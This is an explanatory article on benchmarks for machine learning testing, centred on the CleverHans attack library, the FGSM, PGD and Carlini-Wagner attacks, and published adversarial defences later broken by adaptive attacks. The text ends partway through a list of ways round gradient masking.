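# Benchmarks Built for Machine Learning Testing: CleverHans and Its Successors

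## Why research on testing needs its own benchmarks

Machine learning testing is the search for faults in computer systems that learn their behaviour from data. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program line by line, but a machine learning model gets its rules from training, in which an algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody can find a mistake by reading those numbers, so researchers build tools to look for it. Some generate awkward inputs, some pick out the inputs that a person should check first, and others monitor training runs for signs of trouble. To evaluate each new tool, researchers need something with faults in it.

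A testing benchmark is a shared set of test subjects (programs or models to examine), rules and scores that lets researchers compare testing methods on equal terms. CleverHans, a library of standard code for making inputs that fool models, is an early example. Researchers have mostly borrowed datasets of pictures and records that others built to train and score models. These datasets can be used to measure a model's accuracy, but they are a poor guide to how well a testing method finds bugs.

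### Scoring a model and scoring a bug finder

"Testing a model" can mean two different things, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) traces the difference to two research communities. Machine learning researchers test a model to estimate how accurate its predictions are. Software testers check whether the whole system behaves correctly and look for faults that may make it fail. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, suits the machine learning researchers well. They show the model the 10,000 images reserved for testing and compare its answers with the labels. A model that reads 9,900 correctly has an accuracy of 99%.

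Suppose two groups each build a bug finder and run it on the same MNIST model. Finders A and B each report 200 failures, meaning 200 images that the model misreads. These counts don't show which finder is better. All of A's images might be sevens with a crossbar, a style that hardly occurs in the training data, so all 200 failures would come from one weakness. B's might come from a dozen separate weaknesses, or sixty of them might be smudges that no person could read either. The counts also don't show what both finders missed. If someone had prepared the model with ten known faults, we could compare the finders by how many of those faults each one found, for example one for A and seven for B.

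*CAFD* (2026), a paper on fault detection in neural networks, raises the same problem. One fault can cause many inputs to fail, so two test sets with equal failure counts may expose quite different numbers of faults, and the paper calls comparisons of selection techniques by failure rate "highly misleading". It instead estimates the number of faults with a method from Aghababaeyan and colleagues' *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which collects the inputs that the model gets wrong, groups similar ones into clusters, and treats each cluster as one fault. A test set counts as detecting a fault if it contains at least one input from that cluster. This is better than a raw count of failures, but the 2021 paper describes it as an approximation. The clusters also come from observed failures, so they miss any fault that has not yet produced one.

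Researchers still usually score testing tools by raw counts. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies of tools guided by coverage, a measure of how much of a network's behaviour a set of tests has exercised. For tools that generate new inputs, the most common measure of success was the number of error-revealing inputs they produced with a given amount of computing; 36 studies reported that number or a related proportion.

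### Fault, ground truth and oracle

A fault, or bug, is a mistake in code, data or training choices that makes a system behave differently from how it is required to. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), defines it in nearly the same way and includes bugs in the data, the learning program, and the framework, which is the library the program runs on. A failure is the visible result of a fault. If a programmer rescales the brightness of the training images but forgets to rescale the images that arrive later, the omission is the fault, and the hundreds of misread digits are failures.

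The review *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) notes that "fault" has various meanings in neural network testing, and that some researchers count every deliberately altered image that fools the model as a separate fault. Under that definition, the number of faults grows the longer an algorithm searches for them.

Ground truth is what the organisers of a trial know in advance to be wrong with the test subject, and they score a tool's findings against it. The same review shows how easily an assumption can take its place. Yuan and colleagues compared their new coverage measure with older ones, using as ground truth the rule that a set of attack images should receive higher coverage than the original test set. The reviewers question this rule. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug typically covers less than a full suite in which every test passes.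 The rule was an assumption about how good coverage measures behave, and no one had established what was wrong with the networks. For a counterexample to another of Yuan's orderings, the reviewers used mutants, copies of a model with a fault inserted on purpose, and checked which test sets exposed them.

An oracle is the rule that decides whether a given output is correct. For an original MNIST image, the oracle is the label. An image generated by a tool has no label, so testers need a substitute. One common substitute assumes that a small change to an image should not change its meaning, so the model's answer should stay the same. Another is to run several models on one input and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Both can go wrong. A distortion may turn a 4 into a 9, and Marijan and Gotlieb point out that separately built systems can share the same mistake. *Testing Neural Networks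 via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026), which presents a new generator, counts a change of prediction relative to the starting image as a failure, but explicitly treats it as a sign of instability and not necessarily a wrong answer.

### Attacks, defences and budgets

Much of the work on robustness uses its own terms. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. A defence is a change to a model or its training meant to make attacks fail.

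"Slightly" needs a number, since an attacker with no limit could simply swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the rules allow, measured by a stated norm (a way of measuring size). Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single value in the image may move by more than ε. Given an image x with the correct label y, an attack on a model f therefore looks for an altered image x′ such that

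max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where i runs over all the values in the image.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of defences for models that handle pictures and text together, limits the attack to changing each colour value by 1/255. Image files commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the limit is one step on that scale. The attack can change every value in the image, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 of them. The overview uses projected gradient descent with ten rounds. In each round, the algorithm finds the small changes that would most increase the model's error, makes them, and trims whatever exceeds the limit. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results at 2/255, so its figures should not be ranked with those measured at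 1/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Researchers normally report it beside clean accuracy, the score on untouched images, because a defence can gain robustness and lose ordinary accuracy. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 300 of those, its robust accuracy is 60%. A better attack that makes the same model misclassify 750 of them would lower the figure to 15%. As Marijan and Gotlieb remark, a failure to find adversarial examples does not mean that there are none, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on how the model would do against the worst permitted change. Because the figure depends on both the model and the attack, researchers can use it to rank defences against a fixed attack, or to rank attacks on a fixed model, where a lower figure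 means a stronger attack.

### What the 2019 survey found

Zhang, Harman, Ma and Liu collected 144 papers on machine learning testing from 2007 to June 2019, 85% of them published since 2016, and listed the datasets used in their experiments. These include MNIST, CIFAR-10 (60,000 small pictures in ten classes), ImageNet (more than 14 million pictures) and a table of 150 iris flowers. Researchers studying fairness used records such as the German Credit data on 1,000 bank customers. Most papers with an experiment used only one or two datasets. One used 600, but it was about cleaning data, which is easy to try on many datasets.

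In their survey, Zhang and colleagues observed that these datasets "are usually those adopted for building machine learning systems". They knew of very few benchmarks made specifically for testing research and named one, CleverHans. They called for more, especially a repository of machine learning programs with real bugs, which could do for their field what Defects4J had done for ordinary software.

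*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, because testing researchers too rarely used real bugs and their studies were often hard to compare or reproduce. It has since grown to 854 bugs from 17 projects. Each bug comes with a faulty version of the program, a repaired version, and a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. Anyone can run a bug finder on the faulty version and check whether it finds the bug.

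A machine learning counterpart to Defects4J is harder to build. Each Java bug in that collection makes a test fail every time, and one change to the source code fixes it. The survey explains that a model's poor accuracy may come from the data, the program and the framework together. A bug may also have no visible effect. The survey cites an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues inserted bugs into Weka, a library of older learning algorithms. Among the altered programs that still ran and differed in logic, between 8% and 40% were statistically indistinguishable from the originals in performance. It would be difficult to write a single failing test for these programs, as Defects4J does for its bugs.

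### Whether the shortage persists

The shortage of benchmarks has eased since 2019. Researchers have responded to the call for them with several collections of real bugs in machine learning programs, and they continue to release new resources, such as *Deep4ge* (2026), a set of neural network programs with inserted faults and records of how each training run went.

Testing research still relies heavily on a few image datasets. Among the 89 studies up to April 2025 that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 64 use MNIST, 48 use CIFAR-10 and 25 use ImageNet. The most common model is LeNet, a small early network for reading digits, which appears in 50 studies. Sound, tables and other kinds of data are rare. These figures cover only one branch of testing, and papers that use MNIST may also use better data. Guo and colleagues also name the lack of standardised benchmarks and evaluation protocols as a major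 challenge, six years after Zhang's survey called for more benchmarks.

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) studied fuzzing, which means repeatedly altering known inputs and keeping the alterations that look promising. It tested 84 configurations on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100, a set of house numbers and a set of German traffic signs. The fuzzing tool starts with images that the model classifies correctly and applies changes such as fog, blur or altered brightness. If the model misclassifies the altered image, the tool records a "corner case". The paper's new rule for choosing starting images produced corner cases from about 78% of the available images, compared with 65% and 7% for two older rules.

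That helps an engineer choose settings. The study also measures running time, coverage and the benefit of retraining on the corner cases, none of which requires knowing which faults the models had. It doesn't establish whether a given corner case exposes a new fault or one that earlier cases had already exposed.

### Why researchers borrow

Guo and colleagues describe labelled test data as costly and labour-intensive, and some of it needs experts to label it. Vekariya and colleagues raise the same problem at the start of their paper. Zhang's survey suggests that the expense of training and testing models is one reason so many papers use only one or two datasets. A repository of real bugs takes even more work per item. The maintainers of Defects4J reviewed each fix by hand and removed every change unrelated to the bug.

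Borrowed datasets also come with labels. An image's label serves as an oracle for that image, and at least a plausible one for slightly altered versions of it. Zhang and colleagues think these ready-made oracles help explain why 119 of their 144 papers tested supervised learning, where the training data is labelled, while three tested unsupervised learning and one tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They add that supervised learning was also the most familiar kind.

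Researchers also reuse earlier benchmarks and metrics so that they can compare results. Vekariya and colleagues describe MNIST with a LeNet model as a "well-established baseline" for fuzzing. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adopts the failure count, citing earlier papers that used it, as does the paper on the Bayesian-guided generator, also from June 2026. This is reasonable for each author individually, because a new tool would struggle to persuade readers without results they could compare with those of older tools.

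However, results from different papers are less comparable than they look. Guo and colleagues found that studies differ in their experimental set-ups, how they treat the data and how they define their measures. *FuzzInsight* deliberately sets no strict norm budget, because fog or a change of light alters the whole image. A tool that can add fog searches a different space from one that can change each pixel value by 1/255. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation* can also test several models together, and in that mode a failure means that the models disagree. Two papers may therefore report the same number of failures from the same set of digits, even though the failures have little else in common.

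### ObjectNet, a collection for testing only

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, released 50,000 photographs of household objects in 2019, solely for testing. Paid workers took the pictures in their own homes, following instructions that randomly varied the object's rotation, the background and the viewpoint, so that a model could not rely on chairs standing upright in the usual sort of room. The collection has no training set, and its terms forbid anyone to update any model's parameters on the images for any reason. This rules out the common practice of fine-tuning, in which a trained model gets some extra training on new data. Each image also has a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove on the fly before a test. The border marks the picture as test material, so that a reverse image search can show whether it has slipped into someone's training set. Misuse is still possible,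 because the terms depend on users' honesty and the border only helps to catch a leak. Image recognisers did 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the team had run the recognisers on whole scenes with several objects in them. He estimated that isolating the objects recovered around 10–15% of the performance loss, though he agreed that the collection remains hard. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). ObjectNet gives a cleaner estimate of how well a recogniser copes with unfamiliar views, but it supplies no list of faults in any recogniser against which to score a bug finder.

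## CleverHans: standard code for making adversarial examples

CleverHans is a free Python library of attacks on machine learning models. Unlike ObjectNet, which gives researchers pictures and leaves the method of testing to them, CleverHans provides the attack code, and the user brings a trained model and some labelled inputs. The library turns those inputs into adversarial examples, and the user then measures the model's robust accuracy on them.

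### Origin and name

Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and Nicolas Papernot, then at Pennsylvania State University, started CleverHans in September 2016. According to the project's release notes, CleverHans Lab's *Releases*, the first public version contained one attack and a tutorial on MNIST. By June 2018, the technical report describing the library had 25 authors, including Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, who had each helped invent an attack included in the library.

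CleverHans is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions. He had only learned to read social cues from the people around him, and he failed when he could not see their faces. Bob Sturm used the story in a talk and a paper about systems that analyse music. In the CleverHans documentation, the maintainers compare the horse to models that score very well on test data resembling their training data but do badly on other inputs because they never learned the task.

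The technical report *cleverhans v0.1* (2016) describes the problem the library addresses. If a researcher tests a new defence with their own attack code and the model still classifies most images correctly, the model may be robust, or the attack code may be faulty. Faulty attack code is easy to miss because it makes the researcher's own defence look better, whereas a bug in most software makes the results worse, so somebody looks for it. Results from two groups that each wrote their own attacks are also not comparable. The report proposes a reference implementation, meaning code for each attack that everyone agrees to use.

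### What the library provides

Version 2.0.0, released in August 2017, gave the library a uniform structure built on two classes, or code templates. The Model class wraps a researcher's network in a standard interface so that any attack can query it in the same way. The documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module* describes a helper that turns an ordinary function into such a model, with each layer's output available by name. The Attack class gives attacks a standard interface too, so researchers can replace one attack with another without rewriting the experiment, and outsiders can add their own.

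The library also includes adversarial training, a defence that generates adversarial examples against a model as it learns and trains it on them. The first release included this defence so that researchers could test new attacks against a standard one.

CleverHans doesn't come with a test set or an official table of results. Version 3.0.0 added a module for loading datasets and a "model zoo" of networks, but the user still chooses the images and the model. It therefore supplies only part of a testing benchmark as section 1 defined it, with methods and some reporting rules but no shared test subjects. Two papers can use identical attack code and still report results that aren't comparable, if one attacks a small network on MNIST and the other a large one on CIFAR-10.

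### The fast gradient sign method

The attack in the first release was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a faster alternative to the numerical searches used at the time.

Training relies on a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a model with parameters θ gives a bad answer for an input x with label y. The training algorithm works out how J would respond to a small change in each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. FGSM uses the same calculation on the image. It leaves the parameters alone, works out how J would respond to a small change in each pixel value, and moves every value in the direction that increases J:

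x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient, a list with one number for each value in the image. The sign function replaces each number with +1 or −1 (or 0 if it is exactly zero), so each value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget ε. The 2018 edition of the technical report omits the sign function from this formula. Read literally, that version would move each value in proportion to its gradient, and it would hardly alter an image that the model classifies with great confidence, since the gradients there are close to zero.

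Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a crude step works by considering a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the attack can shift the total by εmn. With ε and m both at 0.01, the shift is about 0.08 for a digit image of 784 pixels and about 15 for an image of 150,528 values. The second shift is larger because more values change, each by the same small amount, and every change pushes the total in the same direction. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

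With ε = 0.25 on MNIST images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, the attack raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after changes of this size, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a loss that weighted clean images and FGSM examples equally, regenerating the FGSM examples as the network changed. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them does little to protect a network against deliberately chosen changes.

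### How half a budget makes a model look robust

A model with three inputs is enough to show what a coding error does. Let it compute the score

w·x − 0.5, with w = (2, −1, 0.5),

and give the positive label whenever the score is above zero. For x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) the score is 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the label is positive. Assume that this is correct.

To raise the loss, an attack has to lower the score, so it moves each input against the sign of its weight. The first and third inputs go down, and the second goes up. With a budget of 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 to −0.15, which flips the label.

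Suppose a mistake in the attack code makes it move each input by only 0.05. The programmer might have set the budget for pixels running from 0 to 1, while the model expects them to run from −1 to 1, where a step of 0.1 equals 0.05 on the original scale. The score then falls by 0.175, to 0.025.

| Version of the input | Values | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | positive |
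| Correct attack, ε = 0.1 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.15 | negative |
| Faulty attack, half the budget | (0.45, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.025 | positive |

The faulty program runs without an error and reports that the model withstood an attack with ε = 0.1, but any ε above 0.2/3.5, or about 0.057, is enough to flip the label.

For a linear model like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. If a correct implementation of FGSM fails on such a model, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Because neural networks are not linear, a correct attack can fail on them even when an adversarial example exists.

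### Repeating the step

The basic iterative method takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeat

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε. Clip keeps every value within ε of the original and within the valid range of 0 to 255. The method recalculates the gradient before each step because a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it halfway along. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 8 that is ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to change by the full ε.

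They compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, using the Inception v3 network. Even at ε = 2, FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy, but raising ε had little further effect until it passed 32, by which point the noise was beginning to destroy the content of the pictures. The iterative method fooled the network more often at ε below 48 and left the content intact. A variant pushes the image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that the network mistakes a sled dog for an aeroplane rather than for another breed of sled dog. The paper warns that none of these methods guarantees a misclassification.

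Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the repeated step projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this is the same trimming as before. Unlike the basic iterative method, PGD starts at a random point within the budget, increases the loss from there, and can start again from other random points. The attack succeeds on an image if any of these runs fools the model.

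Restarts matter because PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss even if higher ones exist. To measure how much this weakens the attack, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were all similar. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better adversarial examples than PGD does. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

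The paper describes attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is any change within the budget. The attack handles the maximum inside the brackets, and adversarial training handles the minimum outside. Networks trained this way kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks the team tried. Mądry and colleagues invited others to break both networks, and version 2.0.0 of CleverHans included an interface to that challenge.

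### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the greatest damage. The attack that Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) starts from the damage, a chosen wrong label t, and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In its ℓ₂ form, where the size of a change is its ordinary straight-line length, the attack minimises

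‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, and the attacker wants "dog". Then f is 2, and it falls as the attack alters the image and closes the gap. With κ = 0, f stops at zero once the two scores are equal, and from then on the attack only makes the change to the image smaller. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until "dog" leads by κ, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence.

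Pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, and many optimisation algorithms handle such limits badly. Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by writing the image as x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1). Since tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, x′ is a valid image whatever v is. The Adam optimiser can then adjust v freely.

The constant c sets the balance between the two goals. The attack leaves the image nearly unchanged and correctly labeled if c is too small, and changes the image more than necessary if c is too large. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper on a rival library, describes a version that uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. For attackers who will accept any wrong label, *Torchattacks* (2020), which presents a collection of attacks for PyTorch, gives a version in which f is the true label's score minus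 the highest score among the other labels, again with a floor of −κ.

On the three-input model above, the smallest ℓ₂ change that reaches the boundary has a length of 0.2/√5.25, or about 0.087. It moves each input in proportion to its weight, giving roughly (0.424, 0.438, 0.181). The first input moves by 0.076, more than the 0.057 needed when all three move by the same amount, but the equal change has a greater ℓ₂ length, 0.099. Each change is the smallest under its own norm, so a budget means little unless its norm is stated.

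All this searching takes time. The documentation says that the attack finds smaller changes than others do and is often much slower.

### The other attacks

The remaining attacks in the library, across its versions, include the following.

- L-BFGS, an early and expensive method, finds a small adversarial change by general-purpose numerical optimisation.
- The saliency map attack (JSMA) estimates which few pixels matter most for a chosen wrong label and changes only those.
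- DeepFool pretends that the model is linear near the image, steps towards the closest boundary between labels, and repeats. Marijan and Gotlieb note that it cannot guarantee the smallest change.
- The elastic-net attack (EAD) adds a penalty on the sum of absolute changes to the Carlini-Wagner objective, so it tends to alter fewer pixels.
- The momentum iterative method carries over part of each earlier step, which keeps the search from changing direction at every round.
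- The virtual adversarial method seeks the small change that most alters the model's output probabilities, and needs no label to do so.
- SPSA uses no gradients. It estimates the slope from the model's answers to randomly altered copies of the image.
- The spatial attack rotates and shifts the picture.

### Rules for reporting and for version numbers

The maintainers ask anyone who publishes a result to use a numbered release, either the latest or the one used in the earlier paper they are comparing with. They also ask for the name of the attack and every setting that affects its behaviour. The documentation for version 1.0.0 gives an example sentence with an invented result, in which FGSM with an ε of 0.3 leaves a test accuracy of 71.3%. The current instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, use the same accuracy but specify a "max-norm" ε of 0.3.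 Max norm is another name for ℓ∞. The older example was ambiguous because it didn't name the norm.

Poorly chosen settings can weaken an attack as much as a bug in the code. Suppose the basic iterative method runs with ε = 8 and a step size of 1, but for four rounds instead of the ten that Kurakin and colleagues would use. No pixel can then move by more than 4, so the attack uses only half its budget, like the faulty program in the worked example, even though the code is correct. Readers can catch this only if the paper gives the number of rounds and the step size.

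Software projects often number their releases in three parts, such as 2.1.0, and raise the first number when programs written for the old version may stop working. CleverHans also raises the first number when a bug fix changes benchmark results. This happened within weeks of the launch, when version 1.0.0, released in November 2016, fixed a bug that had weakened both the training of models and the construction of adversarial examples, and another that could overestimate accuracy. Both bugs could have made models look more robust than they were, which the library was meant to prevent. The notes for version 3.0.0, from November 2018, warn that many attacks had become stronger and advise against comparing results from 2.x with results from 3.x.

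The maintainers may not have applied their rule every time. The next release, 3.0.1, fixed PGD's ε argument and SPSA's early-stopping condition. A bug in the ε setting could easily change a robust accuracy, but only the last part of the version number went up. The release notes don't describe either bug in enough detail to tell whether it affected any published figure. Authors are safer giving the full version number than just the first digit.

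### Why a high score is not proof

The technical report claims that the library makes results comparable, and also that high accuracy on a benchmark using standard attack code assures researchers that a model is robust. Such accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, as the library's own maintainers explained in a blog post the next year.

Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, distinguish testing from verification. Testing means trying a system under various conditions and watching for defects, while verification means giving a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of conditions. Finding n inputs that cause failure shows that at least n exist, but security requires showing that there are at most n. The post gives the example of a model that withstands FGSM but may still fail against slower attacks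 based on numerical optimisation.

In terms of robust accuracy, let A(x) be the image that an attack returns, always within the budget. Then, for any set of test images,

share of images where f(A(x)) = y ≥ share of images where f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x.

The left side is the accuracy the researcher measures, and the right side is the model's true robust accuracy. The measured accuracy is therefore the upper limit described in section 1, and it can be far above the true one.

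Running more attacks can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as they share the same norm and budget. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, one attack fools it on 500 of those, and a second fools it on 450, including 60 that survived the first. Robust accuracy is 40% under the first attack alone and 45% under the second alone. An image should count as robust only if it survives both, and 340 do, so the better estimate is 34%, which is still an upper bound.

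Reference code deals with one cause of a misleadingly high score, mistakes in the attack program. It doesn't help if a user picks a weak attack or runs it too briefly, or if a defence happens to disable the attack. For example, if a defence rounds its inputs so that the gradient is zero everywhere, the sign of the gradient is also zero, and FGSM returns the original image unchanged. The model may be no harder to fool by other means. SPSA, which doesn't need gradients, is useful for checking such cases, but several defences that withstood the standard attacks later failed against adaptive ones, which researchers had designed for each particular defence.

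The blog post ends by repeating the claim it had just undermined. Goodfellow and Papernot write that if a defence keeps a high accuracy against a CleverHans attack, "the test conclusively shows that the defense ...", and they say the same of an attack that often succeeds against a CleverHans defence. The first result shows at most that the defence is strong against that attack as configured. The second claim is a little better founded, since a successful attack does produce real failures, but beating a weak defence is little evidence of how the attack would do against a good one. The post also claims, more modestly, that published results are comparable if they come from the same version of the library in similar computing environments. That is right, provided the papers also used the same data, budget and settings.

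Verification would supply the missing guarantee. A verification tool tries to prove that a model gives the same label to every point in a neighbourhood of a given image. Of the tools available in 2017, the first worked only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units, and a later one reached ImageNet classifiers by making assumptions that an adversarial example could violate. Goodfellow and Papernot add that a proof about the neighbourhood of one image doesn't cover images nobody has thought to check. Version 3.0.0 of CleverHans later added code by Aditi Raghunathan and others for certifying robustness.

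### Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Researchers can get most of the same attacks elsewhere, for example in Foolbox, which focuses on attacking neural networks that recognise images. According to release notes reproduced by PyUp, its developers rewrote it from scratch for version 3 so that it runs directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX and attacks many images at once. They emphasised speed, which matters when a test involves thousands of images and hundreds of rounds for each.

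The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation's AI organisation, has a wider scope. Besides altered inputs, it covers poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (recovering private facts about the training data), according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Cankurt's guide *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, updated in March 2026, counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences. ART also works with scikit-learn and decision-tree libraries, so it suits people whose models are not neural networks.

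A reference implementation works best when there is only one, so having several libraries weakens the idea a little. A paper that reports "PGD" from Foolbox may not have run quite the same algorithm as a paper that used CleverHans, because defaults and details differ. AttackBench, a later benchmark, measures how much implementations of the same attack differ.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, list CleverHans, ART and Foolbox among the field's main toolboxes, but object that most such tools generate attacks without offering a systematic way to compare the results. They are also concerned about tabular data, which often represents a category, such as a type of network connection, by several columns, exactly one of which should be 1 and the rest 0. An attack built for images may set two of these columns to 1, or one of them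 to 0.3, producing a record that could not exist. In March 2018, a CleverHans user wrote to the developers' mailing list about a similar difficulty with a model that mixed binary and numerical values.

### The project in 2026

The latest release of CleverHans is version 4.0.0, which Snyk's *cleverhans* dates to 24 July 2021. It supports JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, and dropped support for TensorFlow 1, the library's original framework. The older code is in a separate folder. Papernot's group at the University of Toronto, the CleverHans Lab, now maintains the project.

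Development has nearly stopped. The project's README still describes the library as "under continual development", but the last code change listed by Ecosyste.ms is from 10 April 2024, and its automated check in August 2025 found no commits and no activity on reported issues in the preceding 90 days. SourcePulse's 2026 listing, *cleverhans by cleverhans-lab*, marks the project as inactive. The newest conversation in the mailing list archive, Google Groups' *cleverhans dev*, is from August 2019. The maintainers say they tested the code with Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7, JAX 0.2 and TensorFlow 2.4, all several years old, so a new user may have to install outdated software to reproduce their set-up.

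ART has lasted longer, though its development has also slowed. Cankurt gives its latest version as 1.20.1, from July 2025. beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) found in May 2026 that the last commit was six months old, and rated the project "dying". Such ratings come from simple counts of recent activity. Code for a 2017 attack can remain correct without weekly changes, but it does need to run on current frameworks.

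CleverHans still had about 1,700 downloads in one month of 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, which also recorded 134 other code repositories that depend on the library. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it had 6,426 stars, or bookmarks, in the 2026 listing. Downloads include automated installations, and a repository can depend on a library long after its owner has stopped working on it, so these numbers don't measure how many researchers still run new experiments with CleverHans. In 2026, Silva and colleagues cited it among the standard tools, but they built a new tool for their own evaluation.

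## RobustBench: ranking defended models with a fixed set of attacks

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers that researchers have trained or altered to resist adversarial examples. Its maintainers run the same four attacks on every model with fixed test images, perturbation budget and settings, all of which CleverHans leaves to the user. They started it in 2020, after researchers had repeatedly published defences that withstood the standard attacks and then failed against adaptive ones.

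### Published defences that failed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, except for two that came with proofs and one meant only for attackers who can't see inside the model. The remaining nine were all claimed to be robust in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's structure and weights. Seven of them relied on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy under attack to 9% or less, and one partially, reducing it to 55%, while keeping to the budgets in the original papers. These figures are for the defences on their own, and some of the original papers also proposed adding adversarial training. The two defences that didn't hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training,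 and Mądry's network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

Authors responded by testing their defences more thoroughly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from three top conferences and broke every one, although almost all the original authors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Most of the thirteen added no robustness over an undefended or baseline model. The attacks that broke them used no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

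They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so we can't use the result to estimate what share of all published defences would fail. But they made the choice before attacking anything and reported every case, so they didn't just pick the failures. They contacted the defences' authors, and all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. In gradient masking, a model has no gradient that these attacks can use, even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence makes masking inevitable. They describe three ways this happens and a way round each.

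- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds every pixel value. The attacker can run the image through the rounding as usual, but treat the rounding as if it did nothing when working backwards to compute the gradient. Since a rounded image is close to the original, the substitute gradient points in roughly the right direction. This is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
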